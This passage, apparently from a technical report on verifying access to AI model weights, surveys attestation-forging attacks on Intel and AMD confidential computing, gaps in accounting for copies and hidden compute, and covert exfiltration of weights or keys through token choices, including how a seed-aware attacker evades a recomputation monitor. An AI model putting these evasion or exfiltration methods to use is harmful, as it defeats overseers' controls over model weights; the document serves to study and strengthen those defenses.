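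| AFTUNE, by Jin and colleagues | Ordinary GPUs, with a TEE for the checks | Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B | Training time, storage and chance of detection | The provider's administrators, and anyone with access to the saved checkpoints | Detects widespread changes well and small edits poorly | 11% to 36% more training time; 131 to 304 GB of storage per 2,048 samples |
| Blackwell benchmark, by NVIDIA | HGX B300 server with Intel TDX | Qwen3.5-397B with 8-bit weights | Serving speed | Anyone, because the weights are public; with a secret model, the owner and anyone with root access to the VM | 92.5% to 99% of normal throughput, by the vendor's own account | 1.0% to 7.5% less throughput |

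## Security research on whether attestation reports can be trusted

The evidence from all of these systems depends on signatures. A valid signature on an attestation report shows that someone used a key that the hardware vendor certified. It is evidence of a genuine, intact chip only if the key has never left the chip. Anyone who has copied the key can write a report on an ordinary laptop, with the auditor's nonce and the expected measurement, and it will pass the usual checks.

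An attacker can also leave the key in the chip and corrupt the measurement that the chip signs. Either way, the auditor receives a valid report about software that isn't running. In 2025 and 2026, researchers demonstrated both kinds of forgery on server processors. Some attacks require physical access to the server, and others require only control of its host software. An auditor can often counter the software attacks by requiring new firmware, but this rarely helps against the physical ones.

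### Attacks that require physical access

Four findings involve a small device that an attacker attaches to the server:

- WireTap (2025) exposed SGX attestation keys on Intel's third-generation Xeon servers.
- Battering RAM (2025) gave attackers access to memory that SGX protects on the same Intel servers, and KU Leuven (2025), the university behind the research, says that it also works on AMD servers.
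- TEE.fail (2025) extracted keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP systems, and SecurityWeek reports that attackers could use stolen attestation keys to run AI workloads without the protections of NVIDIA's confidential computing.
- DDRop (2026) affects Intel TDX, newer versions of SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, and on TDX it let De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, forge the launch measurement in a report.

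Intel's 2025 security notice *TEE.fail* lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected, so buying a recent server doesn't avoid the problem. The parts for DDRop cost $159, and an attacker can install the device in minutes.

If a hostile person could have had physical access to an affected server, an auditor can no longer infer from its attestation report alone that the measured software ran or that the weights stayed in protected memory. A valid GPU report doesn't solve this problem, because NVIDIA's design relies on the confidential VM.

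TDX has an optional cryptographic integrity mode with stronger memory checks. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), De Meulemeester and colleagues read another VM's memory only in the default mode. But they could forge the measurement of their own VM in both modes. A forged measurement may be enough to obtain a model without breaking into the real VM, because a key broker that relies on the forged report will send the decryption key to the attacker's VM.

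Firmware updates don't fix these weaknesses. SecurityWeek reports that the Battering RAM researchers confirmed this for their attack. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that no simple software patch is feasible for DDRop. Revocation can block a stolen key, but the replacement key on the same server can be stolen the same way. A lasting repair would require new hardware. For DDRop, the processor would have to detect when memory returns old data. The original SGX enclaves had such a check, but its overhead helped to keep them small. Later designs dropped the check so that they could protect the much larger memory of a cloud server.

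### Attacks through the host's software

The other findings require administrator control of the host, which confidential computing is supposed to withstand:

- RMPocalypse and EntrySign (both 2025) let a malicious host undermine the protection of SEV-SNP VMs on AMD processors.
- StackWarp (2026) let a malicious host run its own code inside SEV-SNP VMs on AMD's EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 processors, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026).
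- Fabricked (2026) let a malicious host read and change the memory of SEV-SNP VMs and forge their reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*.
- BadFuse (2026) extracted the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, as Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe.
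- TDXRay (2026) let a host trace which parts of its memory an Intel TDX VM was using.

Unlike the rest, TDXRay forges nothing. The patterns it records probably reveal more about users' prompts than about the weights, since a server reads most models' weights in much the same order each time. AMD, in its statement *TDXRay*, classes such techniques as known and outside its own product's threat model.

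After the AMD findings, a valid signature and the right measurement are not enough for an auditor to conclude that host administrators have no access. The attestation report also has to show firmware with the relevant fixes. AMD released updates for StackWarp in July and October 2025. The researchers confirmed the Fabricked attack on Zen 5 processors, and AMD lists updates for Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5.

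Requiring a minimum firmware version normally works because AMD ties the signing key to the version. Each chip has a secret root seed, S₂₅₅, and derives a chain of further seeds from it with a hash function H:

Sᵢ₋₁ = H( Sᵢ ).

Firmware version v receives a key based on Sᵥ. Someone who breaks into version 10 can compute S₉ and every lower-numbered value, but can't reverse the hash to find S₁₁. A chip running old firmware therefore can't sign a report as if it were running the new version. The real scheme repeats this derivation for several layers of firmware, including the processor's microcode.

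BadFuse defeats the scheme on Milan because it recovers the root seed, S₂₅₅. With that seed, an attacker can compute the whole chain and forge a report for any firmware version, including one that AMD hasn't released yet, so requiring a minimum version gives no protection. An update can't repair the flaw, because the attack begins with a weakness in code that AMD permanently built into the chip during manufacture. Shen and Qin propose hardware changes, such as write-protecting the place where the chip stores the seed.

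AMD replied that its internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary", because the attack depends on a vulnerability that AMD had already disclosed. This is a poor reason for an auditor, since the chain of seeds was supposed to limit the damage when someone broke into old firmware. AMD could revoke individual chips it knew were compromised, but every Milan server is open to the same attack. AMD uses a separate certificate chain for each generation, so an auditor can refuse Milan reports.

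### Why the vendors exclude physical attacks

Intel and AMD don't dispute the findings on physical attacks, but they regard such attacks as outside the protection they promise for their products. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations for TEE.fail. Intel decided not to give WireTap and Battering RAM entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and it kept its position after TEE.fail. Both companies took the same view of DDRop.

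The exclusion makes sense for a cloud customer, who can reasonably trust the provider not to attack its own hardware. The provider would put its whole business at risk by tampering with servers, and it has little to gain from one customer's data.

If a developer owns its servers, the vendors' exclusion of physical attacks means an auditor must trust the company whose claim is in question. The developer can keep a server in a laboratory for months, extract its key, and use the key to produce reports about protected machines that don't exist. Meanwhile, it can serve the model from ordinary machines where engineers can read the weights. Concern for its reputation deters the developer only if someone is likely to find out.

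Gloria Z reaches a similar conclusion about international AI treaties. The inspected party would have physical access to the chips, so she counts physical attacks as in scope, along with collusion between a government and a chip vendor.

A dishonest company is an extreme case, but a technician, a contractor or someone in the supply chain could also tamper with a server. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that a government could compel access. Locks and cameras can protect against a technician who acts alone, but they are much less useful against the company that controls them.

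### Firmware requirements and revocation

The easiest response is to require current firmware and the protective settings that a report records. For example, Asad and colleagues note that AMD's firmware now tests memory at startup for one kind of physical tampering, and that the report shows whether the test finished. One of StackWarp's discoverers suggests temporarily turning off hyperthreading, which lets one processor core run two tasks at once, for VMs with particularly high integrity requirements. SEV-SNP reports also show whether hyperthreading is on.

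This response makes the auditor rely more heavily on the vendor, which it already trusts, to find flaws, fix them properly and tell the public. Public disclosure can take months. Researchers reported Fabricked to AMD in August 2025 and disclosed it in April 2026, so an auditor that checked a vulnerable server in between would have had no public warning. An auditor that keeps the raw reports can check after each new disclosure which of its earlier conclusions relied on vulnerable firmware.

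Revocation works best when the vendor knows which key was stolen. The vendor learns this if the thief publishes the key, but someone who wants to deceive an auditor will keep the theft secret. KU Leuven says that the Battering RAM attack leaves no trace. Even after the vendor revokes a key, if nobody knows when it was stolen, the auditor can't tell which of that server's earlier reports to believe.

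An auditor who relies on revocation has to trust someone to discover and report the theft, and the vendor to act promptly, even if that means disabling a major customer's servers.

### Physical inspection

An inspector who opens a server to look for added hardware may find a device that an attacker needs to leave in place. The inspection won't reveal that someone extracted a key last year and then removed the equipment, so a clean result is better evidence about the machine's present state than about whether its key is still secret.

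To support a claim about the key, the inspectors would need to follow the server from delivery to retirement. They could fit tamper-evident seals to the case, keep their own camera recordings, and watch repairs. If they visited only once a year without such measures, someone could install a device and remove it between visits. Someone could also tamper with the server in the supply chain, before it reaches the building.

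The trusted parties now include the inspectors, the makers of the seals and cameras, and whoever guards the recordings. Inspection is also expensive if a developer has thousands of servers. The auditor could inspect a random sample, but might then miss a tampered machine.

### Proof of Cloud

An attestation report identifies a chip but does not show where the chip is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes a July 2026 finding that the attested connection can also reach the wrong destination. *Proof of Cloud* proposes tying a confidential VM to a server in a known provider's data centre, where the verifier trusts the provider to prevent physical attacks.

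In this design, the chip manufacturer vouches for the processor, as usual, and the cloud provider also vouches for the server by issuing a certificate for its TPM, the chip that records the boot measurements.

With an ordinary rented VM, the provider runs the host software and gives the VM a virtual TPM. The VM obtains a TDX quote and a quote from the virtual TPM. Both cover the same startup, so their measurements should agree. A mismatch shows that someone has combined evidence from different systems. A match doesn't prove that both quotes came from the same machine, because two servers with identical software produce identical measurements, so the certificates have to identify the machine. Since the provider controls the virtual TPM and issues its certificate, this version depends on the provider operating honestly.

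The stronger version uses a bare-metal server, where one customer rents the whole machine and installs the hypervisor. The verifier doesn't have to trust that customer's host software:

1. At startup, an Intel feature called Trusted Execution Technology measures the hypervisor, the virtual TPM and a small attestation program. It records the measurements in registers 17 and 18 of the server's physical TPM.
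2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those two registers contain approved values. The physical TPM signs a statement about the matching public key.
3. The confidential VM includes a hash of that public key in its TDX report.
4. The verifier checks that the TDX report and the TPM evidence are fresh, validates their signatures and certificates, and confirms that both refer to the same key. It also compares the startup measurements.

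To run the VM in its own building and forward the TPM requests to a genuine cloud server, an operator has to modify the host software at one end. This changes registers 17 and 18, which disables the signing key. If the operator substitutes another key, that key's hash won't match the one in the TDX report.

The researchers proved that, under their assumptions, the design resists such relay attacks, and they built a prototype on Google Cloud with low overhead. The design currently works only with TDX, because SEV-SNP has no comparable runtime registers. The verifier can't judge what the approved values stand for unless the hypervisor and firmware are open to review. It can detect changes to the host after startup only if it asks for new evidence.

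The design adds the cloud provider and the TPM's manufacturer to the trusted parties. The provider must be trusted both to secure the building and to issue TPM certificates. The design offers no protection against someone inside the data centre tampering with a server. It also does not help much when the developer owns the data centre, because the developer would be certifying its own machines. An outside body could issue the certificates instead and rely on tamper-evident cases and intrusion records, but the auditor would then have to trust that body.

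Simpler evidence of ownership is already available for some machines. Google has a public registry of its confidential hosts, and Flashbots, where several of the design's authors work, uses it to check whether a TDX report came from a Google server. A report signed with a key stolen from a server elsewhere would normally fail this check because the key's certificate contains that server's identifier. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* also describes Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement, a signed statement of which organisation owns a platform. The endorsement can work for any hosting company but does not cover the hypervisor, so it complements the TPM evidence.

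The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a public registry that links processors to particular facilities. According to zkVerify (2025), one of its members, several members have to check and sign each entry. This spreads trust over more parties, but they still have to inspect the facilities competently and notice when a server moves.

### Vendor keys and open hardware

All of these responses still depend on the vendor's own keys. Gloria Z points out that someone who can certify a hardware key could produce valid reports for any measurement without having a chip. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA can each do this for their own products. An auditor can't detect misuse of this ability by examining a single report, because the certificate chain would be valid.

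A vendor can reduce the risk by requiring several employees to approve the use of its root key and by logging every certificate it issues. Gloria Z also suggests using keys from additional parties, so that a forger would need more than one key. Another option is to derive a chip's identity from tiny manufacturing variations, so the vendor doesn't have to generate and install a secret. The auditor would still need a trustworthy record of which identities belong to genuine chips.

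Projects such as OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square let outsiders examine the design of security chips, so reviewers might find flaws before an attacker does. Some commercial products, including Chromebooks, already contain open designs. When AMD published part of its Secure Processor's firmware in 2023, a researcher found several errors in it, according to Shen and Qin. The mechanisms that protected the Milan seed, by contrast, had no public documentation.

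These projects cover small security components, and none replaces a whole server processor or GPU. Even with a fully open design, the auditor would have to trust the factory to make the chip to that design and trust the people who install its keys. If an auditor inspects the factory, the public has to trust the auditor as well.

### Using two types of TEE

Schnabl and colleagues suggested that the parties to a model audit could repeat it on hardware from several manufacturers. Suppose an auditor uses one Intel TEE and one AMD TEE, and each has a 0.05 probability of failing during the audit. A TEE fails if an attacker can both forge its evidence and read its memory. Assume for now that the failures are independent.

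If the auditor accepts a result only when both TEEs agree, an attacker has to defeat both to pass off a false one:

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025.

That is one chance in 400, compared with one in 20 for a single TEE. But both TEEs need the weights to run the audit, and a failure of either exposes them:

1 − (0.95 × 0.95) = 0.0975.

The false result is now 20 times less likely, but theft of the weights is almost twice as likely. A developer and an auditor could easily disagree about whether this is an improvement overall.

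The assumption that the two TEEs fail independently is doubtful, because Battering RAM, TEE.fail and DDRop each affect both Intel and AMD. The two servers may also be in the same room, where one technician can reach both, and they may use the same NVIDIA GPUs. If q is the probability that both TEEs fail, the chance of a false result is q and the chance that the weights leak is 0.05 + 0.05 − q.

| Relationship between the failures | False result (q) | Exposed weights |
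|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| If one fails, the other fails half the time | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| Both always fail together | 5% | 5% |

As the failures become more closely linked, the auditor loses most of the benefit of the second TEE, while the developer still faces extra risk. In the middle row, the second TEE only halves the chance of a false result and raises the risk of exposure by 50%. The parties could make the failures more independent by putting the machines in different buildings under different operators, but each extra operator would have physical access to a copy of the weights.

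Agreement between the TEEs is also useful only for claims about results that both machines can calculate, such as a benchmark score or the hash of a finished model. It can't show that either machine kept the weights secret, because a compromised TEE can return the correct score while someone copies the model from its memory.

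## What attested machines cannot show about other copies and other machines

Attestation reports describe only the machines that sent them, even if nobody has attacked the hardware and every report an auditor receives is genuine. A developer could run 40 servers that pass every check and also keep an unencrypted copy of the same weights on a disk in another building.

"This machine started this software" is a positive claim, and one good report is enough to support it. "Nobody else has the weights" is a negative claim. It is about every copy that exists and every machine that could hold or use one, and a single forgotten file makes it false. If C is the set of all copies and A is the set of people who may have access, the claim is

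for every copy c in C, everyone who can read c belongs to A.

Attestation can help an auditor check who can access a particular copy of the weights, but it doesn't provide a list of all the copies. An auditor with good evidence about 40 copies has full coverage if there are 40 and 80% coverage if there are 50, and the 40 reports look the same in both cases. To find out how many there are, the auditor needs records made when each copy was created and some way to search for unrecorded copies.

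### Where plaintext copies can exist

Developers normally encrypt a model for confidential serving only after training and fine-tuning are finished. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that if this earlier work happens outside a TEE, the weights exist in plaintext before the serving system's protections begin. Their design protects the weights only while the model is answering requests, and they warn that insecure backups could defeat it. The table covers a model's life from its first checkpoint to its retirement.

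| Stage | Where plaintext weights may exist | What an auditor could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The memory of every training server | A list of all servers in the run, with attestation reports if they can produce them |
| Checkpoints | Shared storage, including files from abandoned runs | The storage system's record of every file written, read and deleted |
| Backups | A second site, tapes, automatic disk snapshots | The backup schedule and a list of people who can restore a backup |
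| Fine-tuning | A working copy for each project, and the models that result | Job records that name the input and output checkpoints |
| Evaluation | Test servers and outside evaluators' machines | Transfer records, and attestation reports from the evaluators |
| Conversion | Temporary files from quantisation, and the last file before encryption | Logs from the conversion machine |
| Serving | The memory of the TEE | Attestation reports and the key-release log |
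| Debugging | Crash dumps, saved activations and weights, engineers' workstations | Crash-dump settings and a log of exports |
| Retirement | Archives and old disks | Destruction records by serial number, and proof that the keys are gone |

The number of copies grows quickly. Suppose a training run saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for 200,000 steps, and the developer keeps the last 20 of these 200 checkpoints with one backup each, for a total of 40 files. If three fine-tuning teams and two evaluation teams each take a copy of the final checkpoint, 45 files exist before the first attested server starts. The last few checkpoints before the final one are probably almost as useful to a thief as the final one itself.

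Searching the developer's storage for these copies is difficult. An auditor who has the hash of the final weights can find exact duplicates, but a quantised version, a fine-tuned version or the previous checkpoint has an unrelated hash. The auditor could also search by size, because terabyte files are conspicuous. This would find a copy left by a careless engineer, but someone who wanted to hide a copy could split it into small pieces or encrypt it with a private key.

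### Destroying plaintext or never creating it

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to protect models whose weights even the developer's own staff should be unable to read. The developer can train on ordinary but well-guarded servers, then encrypt the finished weights and immediately destroy the plaintext, or it can train inside TEEs and encrypt the weights before they leave.

The first option fits the way developers already train, but it depends on deletion, and an outsider can't directly verify that no copy remains. The auditor could compare the storage system's record of every checkpoint and copy with the deletion records, and watch the developer shred disks with recorded serial numbers. If the training servers wrote only to encrypted disks, the developer can destroy the disk key, which makes every file and backup under that key useless. The auditor can then concentrate on who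 could have copied one small key. Neither kind of evidence can rule out that someone read the weights during training and saved them elsewhere. For a long training run, the auditor has to rely on access logs to cover months of activity.

Plaintext copies must also stay destroyed. If a team later decrypts the model on an ordinary server for another round of fine-tuning, that creates a new plaintext copy, and the earlier ceremony no longer supports the claim.

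If a model is trained inside TEEs, the auditor gets positive evidence at each step and doesn't have to rely on the deletion of earlier copies. Every training server would send an attestation report, and the measured software would generate the encryption key and encrypt each checkpoint before writing it to disk. This evidence is much stronger than evidence of deletion, but published prototypes have trained only very small models from scratch this way. A developer could use this method now for fine-tuning that fits on one attested server, and destroy the copies left from pre-training.

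Even if a training run is fully attested, the developer could use the same data and code to train a near-identical model on unprotected machines. The reports from the first run would contain no record of the second, so the auditor would have to look for the computing power the second run used.

### A second virtual machine on the same host

Attestation doesn't account for all the computing on an attested server either, because a confidential VM's report covers only that VM. Gloria Z calls this "the gaping hole" in plans to verify a whole data centre from attestation reports. The operator could start a second VM that runs a different model or skips all monitoring, and use the attested VM to answer the auditor's nonces. The attested VM can't detect the second one, because the isolation that protects it from other VMs also prevents it from inspecting them.

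If a server has eight GPUs and the attested VM reports on four, the auditor can easily notice the gap and ask what the other four are doing. The processor, ordinary memory and the hours between two checks are harder to account for.

Whether the second VM endangers the weights depends on which copies it can reach. If every copy is encrypted, the key broker still protects the weights, because it releases the key only to VMs running an approved image.

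If the operator can reach a plaintext copy of the weights, the second VM can load it without contacting the broker. The key-release policy then has no effect, and the log shows nothing unusual. Even when the key-release log is perfect, an auditor should still ask whether the weights were ever outside the policy's control.

### How much computing could go unnoticed

Gloria Z gives an example of how little hidden computing it takes to matter. She wrote her essay as a fellow of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has drafted an international treaty on AI. The treaty's "strict threshold" for training is 10²⁴ operations. Her imaginary data centre has 10,000 GPUs, each of which performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, and its operator diverts 1% of the capacity:

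The total is 10,000 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁹ operations per second. One percent of that is 10¹⁷ operations per second, a rate at which 10²⁴ operations would take 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

She rounds this to about 100 days and calls the estimate rough. It assumes that the GPUs run constantly at full speed. At 40% of full speed, the operator would need about 290 days. The auditor would still have to account for all but about 0.3% of the data centre's capacity to rule out 10²⁴ hidden operations in a year at full speed.

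Training a secret twin of a leading model takes more computing, at least 10²⁵ operations, so the same unaccounted 1% of the developer's computing would need more than three years. An auditor who can account for the other 99% therefore has fairly good evidence against a twin of the largest models, provided that the developer has no other data centres.

Running a stolen copy takes much less compute. One copy of a trillion-weight model needs 13 H100s, so 100 diverted H100s could hold seven copies. Copying the weights to a disk takes no GPUs. Compute accounting can limit secret training and large-scale secret use, but it provides almost no evidence about who possesses the weights.

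### Ways to account for more machines

Gloria Z says that checking whether a company's declarations are complete is one of the problems with "no settled design". She compares them to governments' declarations to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but thinks AI is much harder to verify because anyone can copy a model and move it across a border. Several methods could each solve part of the problem.

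| Method | What it can detect | Maturity | What it may expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | GPUs that are missing from a declared site, or present but undeclared | Counting is ordinary stocktaking; it doesn't cover chips the auditor has never heard of | The developer's capacity, suppliers and plans |
| Power and network measurements | More activity than the developer declared, or activity of the wrong kind | Meters exist; their precision for this purpose is uncertain | When the developer trains, at what scale, and how much traffic it serves |
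| Random recomputation | Declarations that overstate the work or name the wrong model | Research prototypes on small and medium-sized models | Prompts, training data and weights, to whoever controls the second machine |
| Site inspection | Undeclared racks, storage and cables | Established in other fields; hard to repeat often | Layout, equipment and the site's own security measures |

An inventory is the natural starting point because the other methods need a list of machines to compare with. For access to weights, it should also include storage, because a list of every GPU would leave out a backup server that has no GPU but holds every checkpoint the developer has made.

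Power and network measurements can help confirm the list. Training and serving draw power and use the network in different patterns, so an auditor might notice a training job in a building that supposedly only serves models. A hidden job on 1% of the GPUs would be much harder to see, since ordinary swings in demand can easily exceed that. The operator could also overstate how much computing its declared jobs need and use the excess for the hidden job, so the total power use would match what the auditor expects.

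Recomputation can expose such exaggeration. The auditor picks declared jobs at random, runs them again on a trusted machine, and compares the results and the resources used. If 1% of the declarations are false, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

An auditor who samples only declared jobs can't find an undeclared one. In one design Gloria Z describes, all encrypted traffic passes through a gateway, the auditor picks packets at random, and the operator must prove that each one belongs to a declared job. This would catch undeclared serving but not a job that sends nothing out of the building.

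Recomputation also adds to the problem it is meant to solve, because the trusted machine needs its own copy of the weights. Gloria Z suggests running the repeated jobs in a confidential VM to keep the model and data private. The auditor then has to check that VM too.

She mentions two ways of looking inside the GPUs. The auditor could require a quick calculation with the declared weights, which a GPU can return in time only if the weights are already in its memory. This makes it harder to swap in another model. The auditor could also check for hidden work by reading the chip's performance counters, which record how much work it has done. But an attack called CounterSEVeillance used such counters to recover secrets from confidential VMs, so reading them could leak the data the TEE protects.

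Inspectors can find an undeclared rack, but they could miss a copy of the weights on a terabyte drive that fits in a pocket. All four methods are better at finding large, active systems than an inactive copy, and none of them works at a site the auditor doesn't know about.

### Weights hidden in permitted outputs

A server has to send answers to its users, so there is always at least one way out. If an attacker takes over the serving software through a bug, they can use this channel without making an unusual connection. RAND's higher security levels limit its speed. At 1 MB per second, a terabyte takes

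10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁶ bytes per second = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days.

The limit must apply to all servers together. If 10,000 servers could each send 1 MB per second and each leaked a different part of the model, they would leak the whole terabyte in 100 seconds. An attacker who accepts a slightly worse model could also shrink the weights before sending them. The limit slows a leak, which helps only if someone is watching for one and can stop it.

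An attacker would probably hide weights in normal text rather than send them as obvious strings of numbers. A language model usually has several plausible choices for the next token, so the attacker could choose one word to mean 0 and another to mean 1. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose catching this by recomputation. The server must choose tokens with a random seed that it has committed to. A trusted server then runs the same prompt with the same seed and checks whether it gets the same tokens.

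Honest servers' outputs don't always match, because GPUs can round numbers slightly differently between runs, which sometimes changes which token is chosen when two are almost tied. An attacker can exploit these near-ties to leak weights. The researchers estimate that the checks would still slow the theft of a 1 TB model from about a day to more than 200 days. They tested the method on open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. It assumes that the attacker controls the serving software but not the trusted server, and it doesn't help if the model is supposed to output its weights.

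The earlier paper sorts tokens into safe, suspicious and dangerous, but doesn't say how to combine these labels over time to decide when to raise an alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) found that an alarm triggered by the first dangerous token went off for every sample of honest traffic in one set of tests and missed every attack by a server that didn't know the seed.

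Their alternative collects evidence over many responses. A response counts as suspicious if it contains a mismatch where the two leading tokens were not close, which rounding rarely explains. The evidence starts at 1, and each response multiplies it by

E = 1 + λ(A − q).

Here A is 1 for a suspicious response and 0 otherwise, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest responses look suspicious, and λ sets how strongly the evidence reacts. If q is 0.1 and λ is 5, a suspicious response multiplies the evidence by 5.5 and a clean one halves it. For honest traffic, the average factor is at most

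0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1,

so the evidence has no tendency to grow. The alarm goes off at 200, which four suspicious responses in a row would exceed. However long the monitor runs, the chance that honest traffic ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200. The full method averages seven such tests with different definitions of "close", and allows another 0.5% for errors in estimating q. The guarantee holds only while the prompts, the model and the serving software stay similar to those used for the estimate.

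In simulations with four models, this monitor caught every attacker who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 responses, and never raised a false alarm. An attacker who knew the seed could confine the changes to near-ties and sometimes escaped detection. The monitor caught every such attack that hid 0.026 bits per token with Qwen3-32B, but with Qwen3-30B-A3B it caught none within 250 responses, even at 0.030 bits per token.

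At 0.030 bits per token, leaking a terabyte of weights would take about 260 trillion tokens, and monitoring might catch the attacker before then. Leaking a 256-bit decryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens, or some 30 responses of the length in the experiment. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that such slow channels can still leak small secrets. This is a serious weakness for a system that relies on encrypted weights, because the serving software holds the key when it loads the model, and someone who already has the encrypted file needs only that key. The software should erase the key from memory as soon as the model has loaded, and the developer should also guard the encrypted file.

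Users can also imitate a model without obtaining its weights. RAND's *Model Extraction* describes how an attacker collects thousands of questions and answers and trains a copycat model on them. The think tank CNAS (2026) cites a US government memorandum from April 2026, which found that foreign entities, mainly in China, were doing this to American models on an industrial scale. Because the copycat has different weights, a developer's claim about who can access the original weights can be true even when others have a model that can do much of what the original can.

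### A draft standard for releasing sensitive information

Some interfaces reveal more than a model's ordinary answers, including the probability of every possible token or the model's internal activations. *Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026) proposes a separate check before any such information leaves a protected system. Attestation establishes that the environment is sound when a session begins, but it doesn't establish whether a particular release should go ahead later.

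The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) hosts but has not necessarily endorsed. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats)* page lists version 04, dated 10 September 2026, as a related draft rather than one of the working group's own documents. Sangam Das, an independent inventor, wrote the draft and has applied for a patent on the underlying mechanism. The patent claims have not been granted, according to *Sangam Das' Statement about IPR related to draft-das-rats-frontier-model-extraction* (2026).

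Version 03 gives the example of an evaluator who is allowed to receive 100 detailed probability responses. The system computes each response but holds it inside the protected environment. It checks the model, the recipient, the type of information and the remaining allowance, then deducts one from a protected counter. The last controlled exit confirms the authorisation before releasing the response. After the hundredth release, the system may still compute another response but won't send it. The counter is stored where restoring an old copy of the VM can't reset it. If two requests arrive when one release remains, only one can succeed.

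This could enforce the export limits that evaluations with interpretability tools need. An auditor would need to know who sets the allowance and whether every exit enforces it, including debugging tools and direct connections between GPUs. Das says a route around the check would defeat the design. The draft describes an architecture, and others would have to design the protocol and hardware. The design also doesn't restrict ordinary answers, and Das doesn't claim that it stops covert channels, so a key hidden in normal text would still get out.
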